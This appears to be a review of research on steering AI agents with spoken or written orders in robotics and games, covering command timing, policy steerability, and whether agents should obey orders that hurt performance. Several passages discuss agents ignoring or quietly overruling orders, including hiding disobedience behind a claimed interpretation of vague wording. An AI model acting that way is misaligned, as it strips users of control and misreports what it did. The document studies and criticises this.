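A new command immediately replaces the current one. When each command lasted five steps, "down" followed by "right" was enough to guide the agent along the shortest route, ten steps long. But longer-lasting commands can cause trouble. In one test, a program that gave advice at random on 20% of steps replaced the human adviser, and the agent repeatedly walked into walls because its last command was still in effect after the corridor ended. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would have noticed and corrected the mistake.

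The advice can still apply after the counter runs out. The agent records it for each new position it passes through and follows it again whenever it returns there, unless the person has since given different advice for that position. This is useful for teaching a route, but an agent told to "defend a bit more for now" would do so again each time it returned to one of those positions.

Participants in a 24-person study found this agent less frustrating and quicker to respond than one that learned from praise and criticism. But the two agents took different kinds of instruction, and the researchers tested different command durations only in simulations without people. The study therefore gives little guidance on how long a command should last.

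A fixed time limit works better for a walk down a corridor than for a football match, where "for now" usually depends on events. A developer could end the order once the opponents have gone five minutes without a shot, or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first. The team should also tell the player when the order ends, since the player may be relying on it.

### When commands overlap

If the first command is "defend a bit more", a second could add to it ("keep the ball"), replace it ("attack") or interrupt it ("everyone back for this corner"). After the interruption, the first command should resume once the corner is over. A rule that the newest command always replaces the earlier one would handle only "attack" correctly.

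Repeated orders cause problems too, as in the earlier example where two copies of a generated program left the defensive line too deep. To avoid this, the software can store the normal position and a list of active orders, and recalculate the line whenever an order starts or ends. If each order moves the line back four metres for ten minutes, and the player repeats the order after five, the result is:

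| Time since the first order | Active orders | Defensive line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 minutes | First | 40 − 4 = 36 metres |
| 5 to 10 minutes | First and second | 40 − 8 = 32 metres |
| 10 to 15 minutes | Second | 40 − 4 = 36 metres |
| After 15 minutes | None | 40 metres |

The list makes sure that every order ends cleanly, but it doesn't show whether the repeated order meant a further step or was only a reminder. A language model could judge this from the list and the recent play, but a translator that receives only the latest sentence could not.

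### When the agent doesn't change course

Sometimes a command comes too late for an agent to physically obey it. A player who has already kicked the ball can't decide to keep it. In other cases the agent could still obey, but its training has left it unresponsive. A robot that is reaching for an oven door may ignore a new instruction to put a bowl in the sink, even though it can do both tasks separately.

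Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, define steerability as the ability to interrupt a policy with a new instruction at any point in a task. A state is steerable from task i to task j if a policy that is doing i, and receives the instruction for j in that state, goes on to complete j with at least some chosen probability. For a pair of tasks, they also define

coverage = (states where switches in both directions work) / (states where the policy can complete at least one of the tasks)

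If the policy can complete at least one of the tasks from 100 states, and both switches work from 30 of them, coverage is 0.3.

A simpler, practical measure uses LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks in one scene. In each run, the policy starts one task, and the software switches it to one of the other nine during the first 100 steps. The test covers every pair of tasks at regularly spaced switch times and repeats each combination ten times, for about 18,000 runs. The score is the average success rate. Three policies that completed over 90% of the tasks without a switch did much worse with one. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.25, MolmoAct 0.30 and π0.5 0.40.

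The cause is the same shortcut that leads some policies to ignore their instructions from the start, but here it appears partway through a task. At first, the scene fits any of the ten tasks, so the policy needs the words. Once the arm is close to the bowl, the image is enough to identify the task. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features alone. It did badly early in a task but was almost always correct once the robot had grasped something.

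To find the unresponsive states without running thousands of tests, they calculate the conditional mutual information

I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L)

Here A is the action, L is the instruction, s is the state and H measures uncertainty. For two equally likely instructions, the result is zero if both produce the same movements with the same probabilities, and one bit if they always produce clearly different movements. Across several models, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with the steerability score. A value near zero means switching instructions can't work, but a high value doesn't guarantee success, because the new instruction may send the arm to the wrong place.

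The *ReSteer* training method has four steps:

1. Find states where the instruction has little influence on the action.
2. Look through recordings of the new task for a nearby moment at the same stage, which can be before grasping, while carrying or while placing.
3. Move the arm in a straight line to that position, let the policy continue under the new instruction, and add the successful runs to the training data.
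4. Retrain the policy, let it attempt more switches, and train it again on its own successes.

In simulation, the generated data alone improved steerability by 8.8%. For the full method, the paper reports an improvement of 11% in its abstract and 10 percentage points in its introduction. If π0.5 started at 0.40, about half of all switches would still fail.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot in a mock kitchen, without the final round of self-training. They report that 73% of switches succeeded, compared with 33% for a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations and 7% for the original policy. Their results for five individual switches average 84%, 40% and 24%, which differ from the reported figures but rank the policies the same way. In these individual results, the gain over ordinary training came entirely from the three switches made before the robot had grasped anything,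 where average success rose from 20% to 93%. On the two later switches, both policies had the same success rates, 80% on one and 60% on the other.

A policy can stop responding to new instructions long before it touches anything. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, told two policies to fetch one of two identical bowls and then switched the instruction to the other bowl. The policies obeyed all 80 switches made at the start but only two of 80 made 15 steps later, when the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing. In another set of tasks, at step 40, π0.5 followed only seven of 48 switches to a different object, but it followed every switch that kept the same bowl and changed its destination. By then, the arm's position had revealed which object it was reaching for, but not where the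 object would go.

These failures limit how much a slow translator can help. Li and colleagues discarded the movements that π0.5 had already planned and made it replan immediately, but success on late switches stayed at 5% or below, so delay was not the main cause. Better instructions from a language model would not help if the policy doesn't act on them. *DeRail* (2026) reports that even a policy trained on the instruction "remain still" often kept moving when it received that instruction mid-task. A stop command should therefore halt the robot directly, without relying on the policy to interpret it.

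A robot can fail to switch to a new task even after it has finished the first. *Causeway* (2026) reports that on a real robot arm, 42.9% of switches succeeded when the change came while the arm was approaching an object, 14.3% when it came just before the arm grasped the object, and 17.1% when it came after the arm had completed the task.

Moving the robot's arm is one remedy that needs no retraining. Li and colleagues move it to a position from which the policy has previously completed the new task, then let the policy take over. This raised π0.5's success on late switches from 1.2% to 93.1%, compared with 90.0% for returning the arm to its starting position. The first method keeps the arm still for about a second while the software calculates, then typically takes 43 steps to move it.

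*DeRail* changes the movement instead. Like Fang and colleagues' method, it exaggerates the instruction's effect, but it compares the new instruction with a competing one rather than with no instruction. On a real robot, this raised the number of successful switches from 22 to 52 out of 80.

A football team can't retrace its steps mid-match, but it may not need to. Sony's fighting agent quickly followed new settings mid-fight, and it had learned from rewards, not from recordings in which the instruction could be guessed from the situation. Tencent's agent learned in a similar way, which is encouraging. But Sun and colleagues changed its settings only between training matches, so their results don't show how quickly a team would reorganise if the order came mid-match.

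### Changing a mission over half an hour

Slower tasks leave more time to interpret a new instruction. Cladera and colleagues tested a drone and a wheeled robot working together in an office park in Philadelphia. The drone maps the area from above, and a planner based on GPT-4o chooses the wheeled robot's actions, such as going to a place, mapping it or reporting to the operator. After each short series of actions, the planner plans again using the latest map and any new instructions.

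In one demonstration, the operator told the robot there had been reports of construction near some roads and asked it to check. The robot described what it found, and the operator then gave it new instructions. They had 21 such interactions in 35 minutes, or one every 100 seconds on average. A search for people involved 19 in 40 minutes. The operator added details as the search went on, such as an area to look in that would complement the drone's route.

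The planner could also correct some outdated assumptions. When the robot couldn't get through a route on the map, the software deleted the route and the planner chose another. This happened eight times in the first mission and 15 times in the second.

These demonstrations show that an operator can redirect a mission repeatedly without restarting it. They are weaker evidence of how reliably the robot follows a change, because Cladera and colleagues counted the interactions but not how many achieved what the operator wanted. People also had to take control for 10% of the first mission and 7% of the second, mainly because of traffic and small hazards such as kerbs and puddles. In an earlier test, a mission failed when the robot lost its connection to the language model. Any system that relies on a remote model to interpret instructions needs a safe default for when the connection is lost.

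### Steering a language-model agent during a task

Nothing changes around an agent that searches for information while it waits for instructions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used such an agent to compare guidance before, during and after a task. The agent, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions by searching Wikipedia. It often kept searching a topic after it had found what it needed.

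A second model, Qwen3-8B, acted as its supervisor. It either wrote a plan at the start, checked the answer at the end, or monitored the search and wrote short notes during it. The researchers tested each arrangement before and after training the supervisor on the results of its interventions. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the words matched those of the correct answers. Without a supervisor, the agent averaged 42.7.

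| Supervisor's role | Change without training | Change with training |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the task | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Steer during the task | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Check after the task | −1.1 | +2.2 |

The trained steering supervisor did best on all seven sets of questions, using about one note per question. Steering's advantage is less certain without training. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, untrained planning gained 2.3 points and untrained steering gained 1.6.

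The supervisor takes 0.3 seconds to decide whether a note is needed and about 30 seconds to write one. Each note applies only to the agent's next action and then disappears, so old advice can't build up. This works for a command like "search for the director's birthplace", but "defend a bit more for now" has to apply to many actions.

Badly judged interruptions can also do harm. In a team of five cooperating agents, an untrained supervisor that reviewed every handover lowered the average score by 7.1 points and more than doubled the number of turns. A trained supervisor in the same role raised the score by 5.3 points.

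The study shows that a well-timed written note can improve an agent's work without retraining the agent. But the supervisor was a model that had trained on thousands of similar questions and read the full record before every decision. A person watching a football match has neither advantage, although they might notice some mistakes that Qwen3-8B would miss. The supervisor was also bringing the agent back to a question that never changed, whereas a player who says "defend a bit more for now" is changing what the team should do, and there is no answer key to check the result against.

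## Should the agent follow an order that makes it do worse?

Suppose the team is a goal behind with ten minutes left when the player tells it to "defend a bit more for now". The team understands the order and can follow it, but its policy estimates that dropping back will lose the match. An agent trained only to win has good reason to keep attacking. But if it follows orders only when they match what it would do anyway, the player has little control.

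Tencent's and Sony's agents both tended to win less often when they followed a requested style more closely. Those losses were side effects of following the style. An order that is simply a mistake is a harder case.

### Learning to win under orders

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) studied this case in a simplified strategy game called MiniRTS. The player gathers resources, builds an army, and wins by killing every enemy unit or destroying the enemy base. The seven unit types beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so building the wrong units can lose the game.

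The game comes with recordings of people playing in pairs. One person, the commander, typed orders such as "attack", "retreat" or "build an archer", and the other, the executor, moved the units. The recordings contain 63,285 orders, about one for every 11 steps of play. The pairs won only 47.2% of their games, against opponents much weaker than the one in the study.

Either the commander or the executor could be at fault. In one example, the commander orders an attack and the executor targets a healthy enemy when a dying one is available. In another, the commander orders a retreat when only a few enemies remain and an attack would win. Xu and colleagues wanted an agent that would play better than the executor but still obey the commander, even when the commander was wrong.

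Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce such an agent. Nobody could write a reward for carrying out "attack" well, so the reward measured only winning. When the researchers gave random orders during training, most of the orders hurt the agent's chances of winning, and it learned to ignore them. It also learned to ignore orders from a model of the human commanders. A policy trained by imitation does follow orders, but it also copies the executors' mistakes.

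The researchers' method, REinforced demonstration Distillation (RED), alternates between the two:

1. Train a policy to imitate the human executors.
2. Let it play to win with no commands at all, and improve it by reinforcement learning.
3. Train it to imitate again, on a mixture of the human games and its own wins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In symbols, RED looks for the policy that wins most often without commands, subject to

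E[−log π(a | o, c)] ≤ δ

The average is over the human recordings, o is what the agent observes, c is the command and a is what the executor did. The limit δ sets how far the agent may depart from human responses to commands. Xu and colleagues kept this average within 10% of its value for a policy trained only to imitate.

A network could meet this limit by learning two unrelated behaviours, winning when there is no command and copying people when there is one. The researchers deliberately built such an agent from two separate policies and called it Switch. They also tested Joint, which pursues both aims at once, and an agent that first learned by imitation and was then trained only to win. The table shows how often each agent won, over 1,200 games repeated with three random seeds.

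| Commands | Trained to win | Switch | Joint | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 57.5% | 51.8% | 57.8% |
| Build the best units | 89.3% | 78.7% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Random | 53.3% | 12.3% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| From a model of human commanders | 43.6% | 7.8% | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| Build the worst units | 15.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

RED made better use of good orders than any other agent, and it obeyed bad orders even though doing so made it lose almost every game. It also beat Switch under every kind of order, which suggests that some of the skill it gained while playing without orders carried over to playing with them. Its advantage over Joint was smaller and disappeared with random orders.

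In the fourth row, obeying commands modelled on those of real people cut RED's win rate from 57.8% without commands to 11.0%. The simulated commander was a crude imitation of a person, though, and a real player might do less damage.

The agent trained to win still obeyed its commands to some extent, even when they made it do worse. Good orders raised its win rate by about 32 percentage points, and the worst ones lowered it by about 42. Xu and colleagues think it kept some of the obedience it had learned from imitation.

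In a more direct test of obedience, each agent was ordered to build a particular unit at the start of a game and had 30 steps to do it. Averaged over six types of unit, RED succeeded 94.5% of the time and Joint 95.5%. Switch and the agent trained to win both averaged 90.9%, although their win rates under random orders were 12.3% and 53.3% respectively. Building one unit at the start is easy and rarely conflicts with winning, so the test is weak evidence of how well the agents follow orders that make winning harder.

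Thirty students played with four of the agents and ranked them by how well they followed commands. The average ranks were 2.3 for RED, 2.4 for Switch, 2.5 for Joint and 2.8 for the agent trained to win. Random ranking would give each agent 2.5. All four received almost the same number of first places, and Xu and colleagues suspect that students favoured whichever agent they met first. Each student also played two more games with each agent. In these, RED won clearly more often than Switch or Joint, and about as often as the agent trained to win.

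The language processing in this work is dated. RED learned its commands from the game's own recordings, and deleting half the words from good commands lowered its win rate from 92.6% to 61.1%. A modern language model should cope better with garbled wording. But better language understanding would not remove the conflict between following orders and winning, because the agent's reward still depends on winning and the player's order may not help it win.

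### When overruling someone serves them better

The best-known argument for some disobedience is that people make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child accidentally switches on manual driving.

In their model, a person knows what they want and gives the robot an order at each step. The robot doesn't know what the person wants and has to infer it from the orders. The person's wishes are a list of weights θ on features of each action, and the chance that they order action a in situation s is proportional to

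exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

Q is how good the action is for the person, and β is how error-prone they are. Suppose a player can order the team to attack or defend, and attacking is worth one point more. The player would still choose the worse order 12% of the time at β = 0.5 and 38% of the time at β = 2. An agent that has seen many of this player's orders could start treating some of them as mistakes.

Milli and colleagues define the advantage of autonomy as

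Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(person's order)]

where R is the value to the person. Whenever the robot obeys, the difference is zero, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that a robot with a correct model, which weighs up everything the person might want and picks the action with the best expected value, never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. The reason is simple: obeying is one of its options, so it departs from the order only when it expects something better. Eventually it follows an order only if the order is the best available.

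The more mistakes a person makes, the more they can eventually gain from such a robot. But their orders are also weaker evidence of what they want, so the gain takes longer to arrive and might not come before a football match ends.

The proof depends on conditions that a football order could easily break.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent and the person want the same thing | The agent wants to win, but the player wants to practise defending |
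| The person knows what they want | A beginner hasn't decided how to play |
| The person's wishes stay the same | The player wants to defend only "for now" |
| The agent's model covers everything the person cares about | The player is protecting a tired team-mate, and the agent has no measure of tiredness |

The first condition rules out using this argument to defend an agent that simply plays to win. Milli and colleagues' robot disobeys to give people what they want, whereas an agent trained to win may disobey to pursue a different goal.

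The last condition caused the most trouble in the simulations, which used ten possible actions and ten features. A robot that was missing some features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still gained from its autonomy. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

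An instruction to do something "a bit" more is vulnerable to this kind of error. Milli and colleagues describe three actions with features [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. The middle action is never strictly the best, whatever weights the person puts on the two features, so the robot will not choose it even when ordered to. A football agent could have the same flaw if its model assigned the same benefit and the same cost to every extra metre of defensive depth. The best choice would then always be no change or the maximum, and the agent would treat "a bit more" as a mistake. To avoid this, the model needs to allow the first few metres to help more than the last.

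Misjudging β, which describes how error-prone the person is, does less harm if the robot uses the weights that make the person's past orders most probable. The error multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. A robot that starts with beliefs about what people want doesn't have this protection, even though it would be the best performer if its model were perfect.

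Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something the person cares about. The robot obeys a first batch of orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. A robot with a good model nearly always would. If only eight of the first ten orders pass, for example, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The people in these tests were also simulated, so their mistakes followed the same formula that the robot assumed.

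### Interpretation or disregard?

Vague orders make disobedience hard to detect. Suppose the player says "defend a bit more" and the defensive line drops back by one metre. The agent may have taken "a bit" to mean one metre, or it may have judged that defending would lose the match and made the smallest change it could. The player can't tell which happened, but could check whether the agent had obeyed a more precise order, such as "everyone behind the halfway line".

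RED departed from the human executors most often on "attack" and "defend", and hardly at all on "mine" and "stop". Xu and colleagues attribute this to better play, since there are many ways to attack but few ways to stop. They are probably right, but the same pattern would appear if loosely worded orders let RED do what it would have done anyway. The students' rankings suggest that people playing the game would struggle to tell the difference.

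Hidden disobedience also makes the player's corrections less reliable. If the agent always defends less than the player asks, the player will learn to exaggerate, and software that learns from those requests will learn the wrong meaning of "much more". An agent that obeys predictably may win less, but the player can learn what each order does.

Outside games, some developers want agents to obey so that people stay in control of AI. In September 2026, Microsoft published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for its own models. Its "single overriding objective" is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). Finishing a task therefore ranks below keeping people in control. The draft requires models to stay within the bounds that operators request, without widening their goals, and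 to accept correction or shutdown by authorised people (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft planned to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

The draft puts its rules above users' preferences, and no user or operator can override its bans on assisting cyberattacks or mass harm. It can't settle how far "a bit" is, because an agent has to interpret a vague order before it can stay within the order's limits. Its most useful rule for this problem is that models must not conceal what they are doing. An agent that drops back one metre because it disagrees with the order should not claim that this is how it understood "a bit".

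### Warnings, limits and latitude

An agent can follow an order while warning the player about it. In a comply-and-warn design, if a player orders a very deep defence, the team drops back immediately and the game displays how much this is expected to hurt the team's chances of winning. Developers could prepare many of these warnings in advance. Based on Tencent's test results, for example, the warning could be that another way of defending wins about twice as often.

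A warning doesn't delay the response as a question does, but it still takes some of the player's attention, so the game should give one only when the expected harm is large. If the player repeats the order after the warning, the agent has better evidence that they mean it and should stop objecting. The warning has to come before the agent carries out an order that the team can't undo, such as a substitution.

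Safety limits are a different kind of exception. The Bonn robot lets users change how it drives but not whether it avoids collisions. The agent looks for the safe action that best fits the order, and should tell the user when a limit prevents it from complying fully. Losing a football match isn't a safety problem, so a safety limit doesn't justify overruling "defend". Xu and colleagues likewise see little social risk in strict obedience in a single-player video game.

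The third possibility is to let the user decide how much freedom the agent has. A simple version lets the agent choose how to carry out an order but not whether to. An agent told to attack may choose the dying enemy over the healthy one, but it may not retreat. This covers much of what RED's designers wanted, though it works less well for "defend a bit more", where the amount is part of the order.

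A player who wants more help could set a margin m. The agent then obeys unless

W(best alternative) − W(order) > m

where W is its estimate of the chance of winning. Suppose a team that is a goal behind has a 30% chance if it keeps attacking and 22% if it drops back. The difference is 8 percentage points, so the team keeps attacking if the margin is 5 points and drops back if it is 10. A margin of 100 points means the agent always obeys. RED's δ also limits deviation, but the designers set it during training, and it measures distance from human play, which is harder for a player to interpret than a chance of winning.

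How well the margin works depends on how accurate the estimates are. If each estimate could be wrong by five points, an apparent difference of eight might be anything from minus two to 18. Small losses also add up. Three orders that each lower the team's chances by eight points would all pass a ten-point margin, but together they could lower them by 24. To prevent this, the software would have to compare each new order with how the team was playing before the first one.

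## Do people gain more control from words than from buttons?

A player could set both that margin and how much the team defends with sliders, so it isn't obvious why anyone should talk to the team. Control over an agent means being able to get the behaviour you intend, quickly and repeatedly, and to undo it. Most tests so far have measured enjoyment or winning, but a person can enjoy talking to an agent, or win more matches with its help, without having more control over it.

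### The case for formal controls

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made one of the best-known arguments against instructing machines in everyday language. He argued that communicating across an interface adds to the work that the person and the machine divide between them, so the wrong interface can mean more work for both. He was replying to people who assumed they would have less to do if the machine did more of the work of understanding. Dijkstra preferred narrow interfaces, which accept only a few kinds of message. Formal symbols follow simple rules that exclude a great deal of the nonsense everyday language allows.

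Players can give contradictory orders in words, such as "sit deep and press them in their own half", that a single slider for defensive depth would prevent. Tencent's translator would turn that order into a complete set of numbers without any warning of the contradiction.

Dijkstra was writing about programs, which may run thousands of times with nobody watching. A player who gives the team an order sees the result and can correct it, so a badly worded order does less damage. Dijkstra's argument applies more strongly to standing instructions, such as the written rules that the Bonn robot keeps.

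Ben Shneiderman, who founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, defended buttons and sliders. In 1982 he introduced the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces that always show the objects and possible actions, let people point or press instead of composing commands, and make each action quick, small and reversible, with a result they can see at once. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), he doubted that "vague statements" of a person's goals would usually be effective.

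Shneiderman's evidence included two search programs, one for houses and one for films. Users moved sliders to set values such as the number of bedrooms or the length of a film, and found what they wanted faster than with natural-language queries. Language software was far weaker in the early 1990s than it is today, and these search criteria were already numerical. Still, a slider handles well most of the parts of "defend a bit more for now" that are hard to translate.

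| Part of the order | When the player says it | When the player moves a slider |
|---|---|---|
| "Defend" | The translator picks one of several meanings | The designers have already picked one |
| "A bit" | The translator guesses an amount | The player chooses the amount |
| "More" | The software needs a record of the current value | The player can see the current value |
| "For now" | The software decides when to stop | The player has to remember to move it back |

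Sliders offer these advantages only if they work as labelled and the player can see their effects. Tencent's Get Possession setting didn't help the team win the ball more often, and the Lose Goal setting barely changed where its players stood.

### Speaking while thinking

Shneiderman (2000), in *The Limits of Speech Recognition*, argued that speaking competes with problem solving for the same short-term memory, while hand movements, such as pressing a button, rely on other parts of the brain. In a 1993 study at Maryland, 16 people did 18 word-processing tasks, with spoken commands such as "page down" and "boldface" in place of the mouse. Speaking made most tasks 12% to 30% faster, since people could keep their hands on the keyboard. But in one task, they had to memorise some mathematical symbols, go to the next page and type the symbols from memory. People who said "page down" had more trouble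 with this than people who used the mouse, and repeatedly scrolled back to look again.

*Interference effects of vocalization on dual task performance* (1984) describes an experiment with a similar result. People did a memory task and a reaction task at the same time. When they responded to the reaction task by voice instead of on a keyboard, they made more errors on both tasks.

For someone playing a football video game, these findings suggest both an advantage and a drawback to speech. The player's hands are busy with the controller, so a spoken order saves them from opening a menu. But speaking may interrupt a player who is working out how to stop the opponents' attacks. The people in the Maryland study also only had to say short, fixed commands. Composing an order such as "defend a bit more for now" probably takes more thought.

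Unlike a menu, which lists the options, a microphone also gives no indication of what the agent can do. *Natural Language as an Interface Style* points out that some language interfaces accept so few words and sentence forms that they hardly differ from typed commands. Modern language models have largely removed this restriction on wording, but the agent's abilities are still limited. A player can now phrase an order in any way and still not know whether the team can carry it out.

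### What a menu can't hold

In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated whether people should give up some of this control. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory, argued that people with too much to keep track of must delegate, and that software should learn their preferences and act for them. Players of a football video game already delegate, since they move one footballer at a time and leave the rest to the software. The only question is how they should instruct the others.

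Shneiderman worried that people can't take responsibility for a helper they don't understand. At one of the debates, for example, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all of them were unusable. The colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was usually a poster behind the speakers.

Words have one clear advantage over a menu because they can be combined. If an AI companion can do 20 things with any of 50 objects, there are 1,000 possible orders. That is far too many for a menu, but a player can give any of them with just a verb and a noun. Pointing offers much the same advantage, since 20 buttons and a way to point at an object would also cover all 1,000 orders. Many shooting games let a player point by aiming at a spot and pressing a key to mark it.

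Pointing doesn't work when the object is out of sight, or when the order contains a condition or an exception, such as "everyone except Silva, drop back". Buttons don't help if the designers never made one for the action. If words give people more control, the advantage should show up in orders like these. A test that compares speech with a menu of basic commands can't separate the benefit of words from the benefit of being able to name a target.

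### Adaptive Command

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Command*, tested spoken instructions in StarCraft II, where players build a base and command an army. Their assistant works in four steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text.
2. Software condenses the state of the game into a short summary, which covers both the present moment and recent developments.
3. A general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o, reads the summary and the player's words, and suggests a change of strategy aloud.
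4. If the player approves, the software adjusts the behaviour modulators, and a behaviour tree carries out the new strategy.

The player can still use the keyboard and mouse to command any unit directly.

Twelve people took part: four novices with less than 50 hours of play, four intermediates, and four experts who had reached the game's highest rank. Each played three games with the assistant and three without it, against the game's built-in opponent on its "Very Hard" setting. The researchers varied which condition came first so that practice would not favour either one. Each group played 12 games per condition, so the number of wins can be worked out from the published percentages. The research team rated how well the assistant followed instructions, and the players rated how helpful it was.

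| Players | Wins without the assistant | Wins with the assistant | Following instructions (out of 5) | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Intermediates | 7 of 12 (58%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Experts | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The intermediates' gain of 17 percentage points is a difference of two wins. If the assistant had made no difference and their 16 wins had been spread at random across the 24 games, at least nine would have been in assisted games a third of the time. The novices' result is harder to explain by chance, because under the same assumption all five of their wins would be in assisted games only about 2% of the time. Both calculations treat the games as independent, but each person played several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

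The novices clearly did better, but they may not have had more control. Someone who has played for less than 50 hours probably doesn't know which army to build. The assistant can choose a suitable one, and its behaviour tree can build it without further help. In one published example, a player describes the enemy's armoured units and asks, "what is the best counter-strategy?", leaving the plan to the assistant instead of giving an order. Ma and colleagues credit the novices' improvement to "basic automated strategies".

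The study did not test novices with a behaviour tree that followed a sensible default strategy and took no instructions, so it can't separate the two explanations. If they had also won five of 12 games that way, the conversation would have added nothing to their results. The study also did not test a version with the same strategies on a menu, so it can't show whether speech was better than buttons.

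The experts are more informative about control because they know what they want. They won every game anyway, so their wins don't show whether the assistant helped, but it followed their instructions poorly, scoring 2.8. Ma and colleagues suggest that the instructions were too sophisticated for it. The behaviour tree may also have lacked the moves the experts wanted, in which case a better language model would not have helped. Either way, the assistant worked best for people who were content with a standard plan. Four experts are too few for a firm conclusion, and the team was rating its own system.

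### F.A.C.U.L.

*F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing words with buttons. Its system controls AI companions in Tencent's *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, a shooting game where players search buildings for equipment and try to escape alive. In similar games, players direct their companions with hotkeys or a command wheel, a circular menu of orders such as "attack" and "retreat". With F.A.C.U.L., they can say "clear the second floor" or "take cover behind that tree".

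A small, fast classifier handles most orders. It splits a sentence into separate commands, identifies the action and target of each, and gives a confidence score. If the score is too low, a language model with 1.5 billion weights writes a short program from functions such as "move" and "attack". A behaviour tree carries out the result.

This arrangement works only if the classifier is unsure when it ought to be. An ordinary classifier may choose confidently among the actions it knows, even when the player has asked for something else. Wei and colleagues therefore trained theirs on unsupported commands as well as supported ones. Leaving out a constant, training minimises

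error on supported commands − λ × entropy on unsupported commands

where λ sets the importance of the second part. Suppose the classifier is choosing between four things to throw, which are a grenade, a smoke bomb, food and water. If the order involves none of them, training pushes each probability towards 0.25, and the low confidence sends the order to the language model.

With this training, the classifier passed 402 of 2,550 commands to the other model, and the two together interpreted 88.6% correctly. An ordinary classifier passed on only 229, and the combined accuracy was 83.1%.

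The system then has to find the object the player mentioned. It compares the description with the labels of objects in the scene and, if that isn't enough, with pictures of them. It ranks the candidates by how well they match, how close they are and whether they lie in the right direction. If a player asks for a cardboard box behind the red sofa on the motel's first floor, the system finds the floor, then the sofa, then the nearest box. A player could give this order by pointing only if the box was already in view.

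The 2,550 commands came from 100 sessions with real players, so they are better evidence than instructions written by a language model. Wei and colleagues compared the full system with a faster version and a more thorough one.

| Version | Correct responses | Commands per second | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and labels only | 73.9% | 2,050 | 599 ms |
| Language model and pictures | 89.2% | 210 | 614 ms |
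| Full system | 87.2% | 916 | 613 ms |

The classifier hardly changes the delay, but it lets the same computers serve more than four times as many players as the thorough version does. Its accuracy is two percentage points lower.

At 87.2% accuracy, the companion gets about one order in eight wrong, or roughly three in an average session of 25 or 26 orders. The software saved each response that players gave a thumbs-up as the correct answer, and expert players supplied correct answers where the response got a thumbs-down. A response that the player merely tolerated would therefore count as correct, so the true error rate could be higher. This method would also count a rival model's response as wrong if it was different but equally good.

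The 613 milliseconds also don't include the time the player spends speaking. At 150 words a minute, "take cover behind that tree" takes two seconds to say, so the companion responds about 2.6 seconds after the player starts to speak. A hotkey for "take cover" would be much quicker, but the companion would have to choose the cover.

Some orders the system handles have no obvious equivalent on a command wheel. When a player says "I'm hurt", the companion brings a medical kit, which is the kind of indirect order Chapman recorded between people. A player can also tell one companion to stay put and everyone else to come over. But the companion refuses an order to do a countdown, because the behaviour tree has no such action. It may not understand "the richest building", and it can't find "the second window from the left on the second floor", which a player could identify at once by pointing.

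### The comparison with a command wheel

Wei and colleagues also asked 24 regular players to compare F.A.C.U.L. with a command wheel, randomly matched human teammates and playing alone. The players chose F.A.C.U.L. as the best of the four for interaction, accuracy in carrying out commands, efficient collaboration and casual play. It shared the lead with human teammates for enjoyment and help in winning. The command wheel came last on most questions.

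The researchers chose people who played often and had already used F.A.C.U.L., so that everyone would be familiar with all four options. This makes the result hard to apply to other players. People who had tried the system and disliked it were less likely to be available. The participants had also had time to learn which orders work and how to phrase them, which a beginner wouldn't know. The study can't show whether a new player would get more control from speech than from a wheel that displays every option.

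The players' ratings are also opinions. Selecting "attack" on a command wheel rarely triggers a different command, so players who rated speech as more accurate may have meant that the companion did more of what they wanted. That would be a gain in control, but the researchers didn't measure it by giving players specific goals and recording how often they achieved them with each method. The wheel also offered only basic commands without targets, so a wheel combined with pointing would have been a stronger alternative to compare with speech.

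### Enjoyment in commercial games

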